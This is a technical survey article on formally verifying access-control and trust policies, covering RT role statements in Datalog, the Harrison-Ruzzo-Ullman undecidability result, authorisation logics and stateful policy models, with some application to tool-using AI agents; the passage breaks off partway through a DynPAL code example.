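# Formal verification of trust and authorisation policies in multi-agent systems

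## What is verified, and why single access decisions are not enough

Formal verification of trust and authorisation policies uses logic and computation to find out what a set of access rules can lead to. A policy sets out who may do what in a computer system and whose statements count in deciding it. In a multi-agent system, many parties each write and independently change their own part of the policy, so a request that fails today may succeed next week without anyone breaking a rule. Researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s, first for multi-user operating systems, later for networks in which organisations rely on one another's certificates, and now also for AI agents that run programs and call software tools.

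*Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough) uses a small company as its example. A system administrator controls a resource. Managers always have access to it and may pass access on, but only to employees. The human resources department (HR) decides who is a manager and who is a programmer, and both count as employees. Alice is a manager. Bob and Carl are programmers, and Alice has passed access to Bob. Eve does not work there.

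If Eve asks for the resource now, the system refuses. If HR then hires her as a programmer, the system still refuses, because she is in the same position as Carl. Once Alice also delegates access to her, her next request succeeds. HR and Alice both acted within their authority, and neither had to know what the other was doing.

The people and departments in this story are principals: anyone or anything that can make statements or requests, which also covers a cryptographic key, a program or an AI agent. HR's list of programmers is a role, a named set of principals under the control of one principal, with the notation HR.programmer (in general A.r, for the role r that A defines). Alice's step is a delegation, because her statement now helps to decide who gets the permission. The authorisation state is the set of facts and policy statements that hold at one moment, and the permissions follow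 from it. Hiring Eve adds a statement and so produces a new state. The states together with the steps between them form a transition system, and a state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from the starting state. With everything else in the company frozen, and only these two additions allowed, there are four reachable states:

| HR has hired Eve | Alice has delegated to Eve | Eve's request |
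|---|---|---|
| no | no | refused |
| yes | no | refused |
| no | yes | refused |
| yes | yes | granted |

An ordinary access decision concerns a single row. *Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss) describes the program that makes this decision, called a compliance checker. It takes a request, a policy and a set of credentials (statements issued by particular sources) and returns yes or no. "No" is the right answer for Eve in the first row, but the administrator cannot learn from it that the fourth row exists.

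The same gap appears when the principals are AI agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent diagnosing a fault. The agent may change deployed software or redirect user traffic, but it must not publish unreviewed code to production. Each change is permissible alone, but together they publish unreviewed code. A list of allowed actions that keeps no record of earlier actions cannot catch this, because the second action looks the same whether or not the first came before it. A check of the final state does catch it, but only after both changes have taken effect.

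Checking the agents one at a time does not help either. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, works with rules that need several capabilities at once. One agent holds the first and another holds the second, and only the pair allows something forbidden. Eve's case follows this pattern, with the hire and the delegation as the pair. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The more useful contribution may be the finding that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks contained a joint dependency of this kind. These dependencies are not security failures, and Spera's company has a provisional patent on the checking method, but the precondition for the problem does look common.

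### Two meanings of trust

The administrator trusts HR to define who is a programmer. The system treats anyone whose name HR enters as an employee. This trust amounts to a policy rule that accepts a principal's statements about who qualifies. Blaze and colleagues describe this as deferring trust to third parties. Artz and Gil (2007), in *A Survey of Trust in Computer Science and the Semantic Web*, classify it as policy-based trust, in which a party gains access by producing sufficient credentials.

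The administrator may also trust Alice not to delegate to Eve, but no rule in the company's policy contains this expectation. One of the definitions that Artz and Gil collect makes trust a subjective expectation about another agent's future behaviour, based on past encounters. In *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues write this kind of trust as T(i, j, φ), meaning "agent i trusts agent j to bring about φ", where φ is some condition on the world. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) divides the expectation into competence (i believes that j is able to do it) and disposition (i believes that j is willing).

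Trust in one sense does not imply trust in the other. HR can be the final authority on who is a programmer and still be careless, in which case the system will act on a wrong entry. Alice may be quite sure that Carl would handle the resource well, but he has no access until she delegates it to him. The two meanings also depend on each other, because a result about whose word counts can rest on an expectation about how someone will behave. For example, a proof that Eve can never get access may assume that Alice will not delegate to her, and the result is then only as reliable as that assumption.

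### Reading a rule, and asking about all states

Many authorisation systems express their policies in Datalog, a simple logic-programming language. Two lines cover the part of the company's policy that matters for Eve:

```
access(X)   :- manager(Y), delegates(Y, X), employee(X).
employee(X) :- programmer(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any principal. The first line therefore means that X has access if some manager Y delegates to X and X is an employee. The second means that every programmer is an employee. To evaluate the rules, a program starts from the known facts and adds whatever follows until nothing new appears. The second rule derives `employee(eve)` from `programmer(eve)`. The first rule then derives `access(eve)` from `employee(eve)`, `manager(alice)` and `delegates(alice, eve)`. The system refuses any access it cannot derive,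 so it would refuse Eve if `programmer(eve)` were missing.

The process always ends, because the rules cannot invent new names and a finite number of names allows only finitely many conclusions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which applies Datalog to the actions of AI agents, lists earlier authorisation languages that also guarantee termination and whose running times grow only polynomially with the number of facts. Li and colleagues write the company's policy in a notation for roles and translate each statement into a Datalog rule.

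Evaluating the rules shows what holds in one state. Questions about change concern what holds in some reachable state or in every reachable state. Li and colleagues call a condition possible if at least one sequence of allowed steps leads to a state where it holds, and necessary if no sequence of allowed steps leads to a state where it fails. The answers depend on which statements may change. In their version of the company, HR may add managers and programmers but may not remove managers, and the administrator's own rules stay fixed. Eve then has access in some reachable state, so access is not necessarily limited to Alice and Bob. Alice has access in every reachable state, and everyone with access is an employee in every reachable state. Li and colleagues regard whether everyone with access is always an employee as the most natural question to ask, because a company cannot list in advance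 everyone who should never get in.

A single example is enough to answer yes to a "some" question or to refute an "every" claim. Proving an "every" claim requires covering all reachable states, and there may be infinitely many if new principals can keep arriving.

Three kinds of program do much of the checking. A model checker takes a transition system and a property, examines the reachable states, and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, such as the two steps that let Eve in. A planner takes a starting state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. If the goal is "Eve has access", any plan it finds is an attack. In Spera's model, agents never lose a capability once they have it, so no search is needed. A plan exists exactly when the goal is among the consequences of the starting capabilities, and *Capability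 Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves that computing those consequences is equivalent to evaluating a Datalog program. A theorem prover derives the property from a logical description of the policy without visiting states one by one, so it can handle infinitely many states, but a failed proof attempt may not settle whether the property holds. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) similarly distinguishes checking a property in the model that a policy defines from deriving it from the policy's theory.

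### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman result

The oldest general result in the field is negative. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a system as an access matrix. It has a row for every subject (a running process, typically) and a column for every object (a file, say, or another subject), and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the matrix. The owner of a file, for instance, can let a friend read it:

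```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
   if own in (owner, file)
   then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A command may test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a fixed list of operations. There are six types of operation: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. A command has no loops and cannot test whether a right is absent. Harrison and colleagues limited commands in this way to avoid building unrestricted computing power into the model. The model also does not fix the order in which commands run.

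A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to a state in which a command can leak it. A leak can be legitimate, since any useful system lets people share files. For the safety test to be meaningful, an owner who is about to grant a right should first delete their own row and the rows of other "reliable" subjects from the matrix. These subjects could pass the right on, but the owner trusts them not to, so trust in conduct was part of the test from the beginning.

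Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells with a symbol in each, a head over one cell, and a finite table of rules. The table determines what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. By a classical theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter its final state.

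In the proof each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. So does the machine's state, which sits with whichever subject is under the head. If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q over the second cell, the matrix looks like this:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
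|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose that in state q over an X the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 holds the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives s1 the right p over itself. When the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject and moves the "end" mark to it. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix follows the computation exactly, and the right that stands for the final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every leak question could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

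Designing a separate algorithm for each system does not avoid this. Harrison and colleagues simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine, to obtain a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer on all starting matrices.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li correct two errors in the 1976 paper. One is a faulty proof about systems whose commands perform one operation each, and the other is a flawed argument linking leaks in general to leaks of a right to one particular object. They also question the definition of a leak, which counts a right as new if the cell lacked it immediately beforehand, even if the cell had held it at the start. The problem is still undecidable under the more intuitive definition, in which the right must be absent from the cell in the starting matrix.

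The theorem rules out only a method that works for every case. Harrison and colleagues compared this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people write particular grammars and prove them unambiguous. They advised considering restricted or individual cases, and later methods all restrict the rules, the number of agents or the question being asked.

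Fixing the number of agents makes the problem decidable. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the simulated tape cannot grow, and Harrison and colleagues showed that the leak question is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. The known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Restricting the rules can make the question much easier. In the take-grant model, described by Blaze and colleagues, rights travel only along "take" and "grant" links between subjects, and a simple search answers the question in linear time. For the role policies of Li and colleagues, most questions take polynomial time. However, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* that safety in the next-generation access control model is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, so no fast algorithm for all cases is known.

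The same boundary also appears for AI agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. With bounds on context, values and running time, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Checking authorisation does not require solving a problem this hard. A policy check can ignore the agent's reasoning and assume that the agent may take any step the policy permits, although it will then raise some alarms about steps the real agent would never take.

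The complexity of the policy itself also matters, because a small addition can make analysis undecidable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that this happens to a policy language for tool-using agents once it includes two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Analysis of a restricted version of the language stays within PSPACE, and that version can still express requirements such as authentication before access, a cap on actions per recipient, and a ban on sending after a permission has been revoked.

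## Writing trust relationships and roles as rules

The two-line Datalog program for Eve's case does not record who wrote each fact. This matters when many parties write facts, because HR should be trusted to say who is a programmer but not who may use the administrator's resource. RT, a family of role-based trust-management languages, includes the author in each role's name, and only A can issue statements that define the role A.r. RT also represents permissions as roles. If SA is the system administrator and Bob is a member of SA.access, Bob may use the resource.

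### Four kinds of statement

Li and colleagues use four kinds of statement, each with its own Datalog clause. The arrow in a statement means "includes". The fact `m(A, r, D)` means that D is a member of the role A.r. Capital letters stand for particular principals here, so variables start with a question mark.

| Kind | Statement | Datalog clause |
|---|---|---|
| Simple member | A.r ← D | `m(A, r, D)` |
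| Simple inclusion | A.r ← B.r1 | `m(A, r, ?Z) :- m(B, r1, ?Z)` |
| Linking inclusion | A.r ← A.r1.r2 | `m(A, r, ?Z) :- m(A, r1, ?Y), m(?Y, r2, ?Z)` |
| Intersection inclusion | A.r ← B1.r1 ∩ B2.r2 | `m(A, r, ?Z) :- m(B1, r1, ?Z), m(B2, r2, ?Z)` |

If several statements define the same role, its members are all the principals that at least one of them brings in.

A simple member statement relies only on its author. If SA writes SA.access ← Bob, Bob may use the resource but cannot give other people access to it. To let him do that, SA must also add SA.access ← Bob.access.

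That addition is a simple inclusion, so SA now accepts everyone Bob puts into his access role, today or later, without seeing the names first. If Bob defines his role by including one of Carl's, SA also accepts everyone Carl puts into that role, although SA never mentioned Carl. A simple inclusion delegates nothing by itself only when both roles belong to the same principal, as in A.r ← A.r1.

Linking inclusion delegates to all the members of a role at once. The author of A.r ← A.r1.r2 trusts every member of A.r1 to say who belongs in r2, and also trusts whoever controls A.r1 to choose suitable members. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework*, illustrate this with EPub, a fictitious web publisher that offers a student discount. EPub cannot know every university, so it relies on an accrediting board, ABU:

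```
EPub.university ← ABU.accredited
EPub.student    ← EPub.university.stuID
```

If ABU accredits StateU and StateU issues Alice a student ID, she qualifies for EPub's student discount even if EPub has never heard of StateU. Some earlier systems could delegate only permissions, not attributes such as being a student. With those systems, each shop would have had to give its discount permission to the university, which would then have had to delegate each shop's permission to each student separately.

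Linking also requires the members of A.r1 to use the role name in the same sense. If one university put visiting library users into its stuID role, those visitors would get the discount too. RT therefore lets credentials refer to a published document that explains what each role name means and when to issue a credential for it.

Intersection inclusion divides the trust between B1 and B2, so neither can admit anyone alone but either can keep someone out. EPub uses it to limit the discount to students who are also preferred customers, a status that EPub's parent organisation decides.

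### The company policy in ten statements

The whole policy of the company from the previous section takes ten statements:

| No. | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SA.access ← SA.manager | Managers have access |
| 2 | SA.access ← SA.delegatedAccess ∩ HR.employee | So do employees to whom someone has delegated it |
| 3 | SA.manager ← HR.manager | HR decides who is a manager |
| 4 | SA.delegatedAccess ← SA.manager.access | Any manager may delegate |
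| 5 | HR.employee ← HR.manager | Managers are employees |
| 6 | HR.employee ← HR.programmer | Programmers are employees |
| 7 | HR.manager ← Alice | Alice is a manager |
| 8 | HR.programmer ← Bob | Bob is a programmer |
| 9 | HR.programmer ← Carl | Carl is a programmer |
| 10 | Alice.access ← Bob | Alice delegates to Bob |

To find the members of each role, a program applies the clauses in rounds:

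1. Statements 7 to 10 give four facts: Alice is in HR.manager, Bob and Carl are in HR.programmer, and Bob is in Alice.access.
2. Statement 3 puts Alice into SA.manager. Statements 5 and 6 put Alice, Bob and Carl into HR.employee.
3. Statement 1 puts Alice into SA.access. Statement 4 finds that Alice is in SA.manager and Bob is in Alice.access, so it puts Bob into SA.delegatedAccess.
4. Bob is now in both SA.delegatedAccess and HR.employee, so statement 2 puts him into SA.access.
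5. Nothing new follows, and the program stops.

Alice and Bob therefore have access. The system refuses Carl because he meets neither of the two conditions for access. Statement 1 requires membership of SA.manager, whose members all come from HR.manager, and HR lists only Alice there. Statement 2 requires membership of SA.delegatedAccess, and no manager has put Carl in an access role.

Statement 4 does not limit whom a manager may name. Alice could add a stranger to Alice.access, and the stranger would immediately enter SA.delegatedAccess. Only the intersection in statement 2 keeps the stranger out of SA.access, so the limit on Alice depends on HR's list of employees. A separate declaration, the restriction rule, specifies which of the ten statements may later change.

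Evaluation takes at most cubic time in the number of statements, n. Each statement becomes one clause and mentions only a few names, so the number of different names grows at most in proportion to n. No clause has more than two variables, so there are at most about n² ways to fill in the names in one clause, and at most about n³ filled-in clauses altogether. Computing everything that follows from the filled-in clauses takes time proportional to their total size.

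The company has ten names, of which five are principals and five are role names. Statement 4 has two variables and gives 10 × 10 = 100 filled-in clauses. The five other inclusion statements have one variable each and give 5 × 10 = 50, and the four member statements give one each. The total is 154, well below the n³ estimate of 1,000.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

Another tradition describes the same relationships in terms of what principals say. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, published in 1993, start from the formula "A says s", meaning that principal A asserts the statement s. The statement may be a fact or a request, such as that a server should delete a file. Two further expressions describe trust:

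- "A controls s" is short for "if A says s, then s". It means that A's word is enough on this one matter. An access control list is a collection of such formulas.
- "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too.

Suppose that B may decide whether to delete a file and wants A to be able to act for B. Abadi, in *Calculi for Access Control*, gives this case, which takes three steps from four assumptions:

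```
1. B controls (A speaks for B)     assumption
2. B controls delete-file1         assumption
3. B says (A speaks for B)         assumption
4. A says delete-file1             assumption
5. A speaks for B                  from 1 and 3
6. B says delete-file1             from 4 and 5
7. delete-file1                    from 2 and 6
```

Cryptographic keys need no special treatment, because a key is a principal. When a message verifies under key K, the server records that K says it. If an authority that the server trusts has certified that K speaks for B, the server concludes that B says the message.

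"Speaks for" grants much more authority than an RT inclusion. SA.manager ← HR.manager lets HR add members to one of SA's roles, while "HR speaks for SA" would let HR say anything in SA's name. Abadi and colleagues offer ways to limit this authority. A principal can act under a restricted identity, written "A as R", for instance when a system manager works as a normal user to avoid damaging mistakes. They call R a role, but it is not a set of members as in RT. A workstation B that acts for a user A, and has A's certificate to prove it, becomes the combined principal "B for A". A file server can then consider both identities when deciding whether to grant access, and can refuse a workstation it knows to be malicious even if an honest user has logged on to it.

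### How axioms can grant too much

The four clauses fix a policy's meaning in RT, but in a logic of "says" the meaning also depends on the axioms. A plausible axiom can result in permissions that no policy author intended.

Under the hand-off axiom, if B says that A speaks for B, then A does speak for B. B should be able to choose who speaks for B, and the axiom allows this without requiring B to state line 1 of the derivation. Garg and Abadi adopt it in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*. But the 1993 calculus also uses "speaks for" to express membership of a group. If M belongs to a group G and M says "X speaks for G", then G says it too, and the hand-off axiom makes X a member. Any member could therefore admit anyone. Abadi and colleagues rejected it as a general axiom for this reason, and left policy authors to assume it where it is appropriate.

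A second tempting axiom is that every principal says everything that is true. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, this has the odd consequence that whenever a principal A says s, either s is true or A says everything. If s is false, then "not s" is true, so A also says "not s". A has then contradicted itself, and because a principal's statements include all their logical consequences, A says everything. Suppose Bob controls only the deletion of file 2 but asks for the deletion of file 1. It then follows that the server should delete one of the two files, but not which one.

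Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, keep the axiom but use constructive logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so the argument fails at its first step. They also prove that, under a mild condition on the form of the policy, statements by a principal the policy never mentions cannot affect its decisions. A principal that contradicts itself does not make the whole logic inconsistent.

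A rule's conclusion should also name who receives the permission. In *New Modalities for Access Control Logics*, Genovese and Garg consider a policy that concludes "read file1" without naming a reader. Once Bob has made his request, the system can prove "read file1". The proof remains valid when anyone else makes the same request, so everyone may read the file. RT avoids this problem because SA.access contains Bob by name.

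Genovese and Garg also examine how one principal's mistakes enter another's statements. An administrator declares that if Bob says a file is readable, it is. To use this rule, most such logics need an axiom that carries Bob's statements into the administrator's context. If Bob then adds a careless rule that makes the file readable under some bad condition, the axiom carries that result across too. Genovese and Garg therefore add an operator, "ratified", for statements that a principal has chosen to accept. In their hospital example, HR states correctly that every administrator is a doctor, and mistakenly that every employee is one. The principal in charge of patient records can ratify the first rule and ignore the second.

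Whether the axiom is to blame is debatable. Delegating a decision to Bob means accepting his reasons, and an RT inclusion exposes whoever writes it in the same way. Ratification makes the trust more selective, but someone then has to decide which of HR's rules to ratify.

These logics also take more computation to evaluate. Garg and Abadi show that deciding whether a formula follows in their basic logic is PSPACE-complete, whereas evaluating RT takes only cubic time. Genovese and Garg withdrew a proof that their logic is decidable after finding a mistake in it, although they still believe the logic is decidable.

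### Rules that only add, and rules that can subtract

RT is monotonic, which means a new statement can add members to a role but never remove any. A permission can still end, because authors can withdraw their statements. If Alice withdraws statement 10, Bob loses access.

The designers of RT chose this property because a server in a distributed system rarely has all the relevant statements. If a credential is missing, an additive policy may refuse someone who deserves access, but it will not admit someone who does not. A rule with negation can grant access wrongly when a statement is missing. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) illustrates negation with the rule `sun :- not clouds`, which makes `sun` true until someone adds the fact `clouds`. Similarly, if the rule is "Bob has access unless HR has suspended him", a server that cannot reach HR's list will let a suspended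 Bob in. Garg and Pfenning advise against negation in access policies for this reason.

Additive rules, which only ever grant access, can still depend on circumstances that change. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* formalises rules for sensitive files in the US intelligence community. A file can be a "working paper" for 90 days, during which its owner may let others read it. After that the owner must delete it, renew its status, or have it classified or declassified. The rules refer to the time and the file's current status, both read from the system itself, so when the status changes, the old permission no longer follows from the rules.

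Many practical policy languages have rules that deny access, and the effect of these rules depends on how the language resolves conflicts. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, compare two policies over three conditions, c1, c2 and c3. One permits access if c1 holds and c3 does not, or if c2 holds and c3 does not. The other permits access if c1 or c2 holds, denies it if c3 holds, and lets denials override permissions. The two policies are equivalent because they permit access in the same three of the eight combinations of true and false. But if the system refuses access by default and permissions override denials, deny rules have no effect, because any request they deny would be either refused by default or permitted by another rule anyway. Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features make policies more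 complicated and mistakes more likely.

Refusing by default also hides the difference between forbidden and unregulated actions. Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, note that the iTunes terms of sale forbid some actions and leave others unregulated, a distinction most variants of Datalog cannot express. Similarly, the sentence "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog" clearly forbids everyone else to edit, but it may or may not permit every librarian to do so. Halpern and Weissman's language can be used to derive either that an action is permitted or that it is not permitted, so it can be used to check whether two sets of policies contradict each other, for example a university's rules and those of a new outreach programme. No algorithm can answer every question about permissions in unrestricted first-order logic, so they work with a fragment,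 called Lithium, in which these questions can be answered in polynomial time.

An additive policy language such as RT cannot enforce limits on role membership, because its statements can only add members. Suppose the company wants nobody to be both a purchaser and an approver of purchases. Whatever the policy contains, someone can add SA.purchaser ← Bob and SA.approver ← Bob, and no other statement can remove Bob from either role. RT also cannot enforce "nobody except Alice and Bob ever has access" or "at most five people are managers". All of these requirements can hold now and fail after someone adds a statement. Li and colleagues therefore check them from outside the language, before a change takes effect.

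An additive rule can sometimes serve the purpose behind the requirement. The usual reason to keep purchasers and approvers apart is to prevent one person from completing a purchase alone. One RT language has manifold roles, whose members are groups of principals instead of individuals. The policy can use these to give the permission to a pair of different people, one purchaser and one approver. Bob may then hold both roles, but he still needs a second person to complete a purchase.

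### Roles and relationship graphs

Roles suit an organisation that owns its data and gives everyone in the same job the same access, but they are less suited to a patient who may want to open her medical record to people according to their relationship to her. *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (2015) describes how researchers added relationship-based rules to a medical records system. The idea comes from social networks, where a user might share something with friends of friends.

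Google's Zanzibar is the best-known large system of this kind, and OpenFGA is an open-source system modelled on it. Zanzibar stores relationships as tuples of object, relation and subject, such as (budget, viewer, Bob). To decide an access request, the system checks whether the subject has the required relation to the object. One relation can also imply another. In *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025), a user who may write to a smart home may also write to its lights and cameras.

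In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) set out the operations used to build such policies. These operations are close to RT's. A stored tuple corresponds to a simple member statement. A relation that includes another relation on the same object ("every editor is a viewer") corresponds to a simple inclusion. A relation that looks at a linked object ("whoever may view the folder may view the document") corresponds to a linking inclusion. Intersection works the same way in both.

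The most important difference for verification is authorship. In RT, the name before the dot shows who can change a role. A tuple such as (budget, viewer, Bob) does not include its author, so anyone who analyses a relationship graph also has to find out who may write which tuples.

Roles and relationships overlap. A relationship graph can represent a role as a group, and one of the RT languages lets roles take parameters, so a hospital called Beta can define a role Beta.physicianOf(patient) whose members depend on the patient. Without parameters, Beta would need a separately named role for each patient.

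Ibrahim and Li use a relationship graph for AI agents, because a user may delegate a task to one agent, which may then delegate part of it to another. Their graph stores each delegation as a relationship, with conditions such as an expiry time or a requirement to run on secure hardware. The delegation check applies in addition to the organisation's existing rules, which remain unchanged.

Relationship graphs of this kind also have an exclusion operator, which OpenFGA writes as "but not". It can express much of what RT cannot say about purchasers and approvers:

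```
define can_approve: approver but not purchaser
```

The tuples may still list Bob under both relations, but he can then no longer approve anything. The policy is also no longer additive, because making Bob a purchaser takes away his power to approve, perhaps unintentionally. The answer is also reliable only if the system has every purchaser tuple. Exclusion can even produce a definition with no sensible answer, such as a relation that holds exactly when it does not. The systems that Ibrahim and Li build on avoid this by forbidding circular definitions.

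## Turning the rules into a transition system

The company's ten statements determine who has access at one moment, but they do not describe how the company moves from one state to the next. In many systems the policy itself should cause that move, because granting a request changes what the system ought to permit afterwards. Becker, in *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (2009), gives the example of a company that pays by cheque. Any manager may initiate a payment, unless someone has already initiated it:

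```
canInitPayment(x, p) :- manager(x),
                        ¬∃y initiated(y, p)
```

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∃y means "there is some y", so the second condition requires that nobody has initiated p. The rule works only if something records each initiation. It cannot do this itself, because the policy language has conditions but no effects. A programmer therefore adds the update to the reference monitor, the component that every request must pass through:

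```
if the policy permits canInitPayment(x, p):
    insert the fact initiated(x, p)
    carry out the request
```

Analysing only the policy now gives a wrong answer. If the analysis assumes that facts never change, it will find that managers can initiate the same payment repeatedly, and if it lets facts appear and disappear freely, it will report attacks that the program prevents. Becker and Nanz (2007) point out in *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies* that including the program in the analysis is difficult because a general-purpose programming language can express any computation. The part that a policy-only analysis leaves out can also be large. When Becker implemented a policy for national health records in a language with effects, 23 of its 46 rules defined actions.

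Systems for AI agents often have the same gap. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a common arrangement for a team with a daily spending limit. The application looks up how much the team has spent and passes the figure to a policy engine, which returns "allow" or "deny". If the result is "allow", the application makes the transfer and updates the total. The engine has no control over these last two steps.

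There are three established ways to put the changes into the model. They differ mainly in what a state contains.

### States made of policy statements

In the model of Li and colleagues, a state is a set P of policy statements, and a step adds or removes one statement:

```
P  →  P ∪ {s}      someone issues statement s
P  →  P \ {s}      someone withdraws statement s
```

Hiring Eve, for example, adds HR.programmer ← Eve to the company's ten statements. Permissions follow from each state's own Datalog program, so a step never grants access directly.

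This model needs no information about why anyone changes a statement, which suits policies that span several organisations. The company only has to specify which of its partners' roles might change, not describe their hiring procedures. The model also covers incomplete knowledge. If the statements never change but the server has not seen them all, a step can represent the server learning of one more.

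A fixed declaration determines which roles may gain or lose statements, so whether a step is possible never depends on the current state. Li and colleagues leave more flexible restrictions to future work, such as one that stops B from adding members to B.r2 only while B belongs to A.r1. The cheque rule needs a restriction that depends on the state, since a manager may initiate a payment only if nobody has done so before.

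An analyst can still use the model in such cases by allowing the step unconditionally. The model then contains every real sequence of steps and some impossible ones. If a safety property holds in all the model's reachable states, it also holds in the real system. If the property fails, the analyst has to check whether the counterexample could happen in the real system.

### States made of facts

The alternative is to keep the rules fixed and let the facts change. In SMP, the language of Becker and Nanz, a state is a finite set of facts. Ordinary Datalog rules derive further conditions from these facts, and command rules describe requests. A command rule lists conditions and then effects, where `+f` inserts the fact f and `−f` removes it. An online film shop that lets customers watch each film twice needs three command rules, given here in the Datalog notation of the earlier sections:

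```
purchase(x, m)   :- +owns(x, m)
watchFirst(x, m) :- owns(x, m),     ¬seenOnce(x, m),  +seenOnce(x, m)
watchAgain(x, m) :- seenOnce(x, m), ¬seenTwice(x, m), +seenTwice(x, m)
```

For one customer and one film there are four reachable states: not bought, bought, watched once and watched twice. After watching twice, the customer can pay again, but the purchase adds no new fact and neither watch rule applies. A later version by Becker and Nanz removes old facts, so a new purchase restarts the count.

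Their larger example is a health records policy that prohibits anyone from being active as an administrator and a clinician at the same time. Charlie is an administrator and wants to read Bob's record. He activates his administrator role, registers himself as a clinician and registers Bob as a patient. Bob activates his patient role. Charlie then leaves the administrator role, activates the clinician role and asks for consent to treatment. Bob consents, and Charlie reads the record. The plan depends on Bob, who has to make two of the nine requests. The separation rule holds throughout because Charlie never has both roles active, but it does not stop an administrator from making himself a clinician.

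DynPAL is Becker's extension of SMP. In SMP all conditions come before all effects, and each effect changes one fact. DynPAL allows conditions and effects in any order, lets one action call another, and can change many facts at once:

- `+{f : g}` inserts every fact f for which the condition g holds in the current state.
- `−{f : g}` removes every fact f for which g holds in the current state.

The condition g is called the guard. One removal can delete the fact `hasAct(x, Student)` for every x. For example, a university might want all student sessions to end when the supervisor leaves.

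DynPAL also allows "not" in front of derived conditions, which SMP does not, as long as no condition depends on its own negation.

### What one step does

A program executes the body of an action from left to right. If B is the state before an item in the body and B′ the state after it, the possible items have these meanings:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| condition c | B′ = B if c holds in B; otherwise the item fails |
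| `+{f : g}` | B′ = B ∪ {f : g holds in B} |
| `−{f : g}` | B′ = B \ {f : g holds in B} |
| another action | B′ is the state after executing that action's body |

An item "holds in B" if it follows from the facts in B and the ordinary Datalog rules. The transition relation can then be defined in one line:

B —a→ B′ if and only if the whole body of action a succeeds, starting in B and ending in B′.

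If any item fails, there is no B′ and therefore no transition. The system refuses the request and undoes any changes already made. Becker takes this all-or-nothing behaviour from transaction logic, a logic for database updates. Prolog, a logic-programming language, can also insert and remove facts, but it does not undo these changes when a later condition fails.

All-or-nothing execution lets an action check a condition after an update. Suppose an action calls two other actions and ends with the condition that every manager is also a registered user. If the two actions make an unregistered person a manager, the final condition fails and the promotion never takes effect. No other request runs in the intermediate state, so it does not count as a reachable state of the transition system.

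A refused request does not change the state, so a rule such as "lock the account after three failed attempts" needs a separate action that succeeds and records the failure. Designers of policy engines for AI agents also choose to have refusals leave the state unchanged. *Tether* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof that a rejected action has no effect on the security state.

Becker also requires each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state. An action may therefore have only one rule, and apart from the variables inside a bulk update, every variable in an effect must be a parameter of the action. This excludes a rule like `a() :- p(x), +q(x)`, in which the inserted fact would depend on which x the program found. The restriction does not suit every application. For example, a customer who plays a song may hold several licences, any of which could be used to play it. DynPAL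 can express this if the requirement is relaxed, but the analysis becomes much harder.

### The payment example, step by step

The cheque policy in DynPAL has three actions, slightly abbreviated here:

```
init(x, p)   :- isMgr(x), ¬∃y initiated(y, p),
                +initiated(x, p)

cancel(x, p) :- isMgr(x), initiated(y, p), ¬∃z authorised(z, p),
                −{initiated(v, p) : initiated(v, p)}

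auth(x, p)   :- isMgr(x), ¬∃z authorised(z, p),
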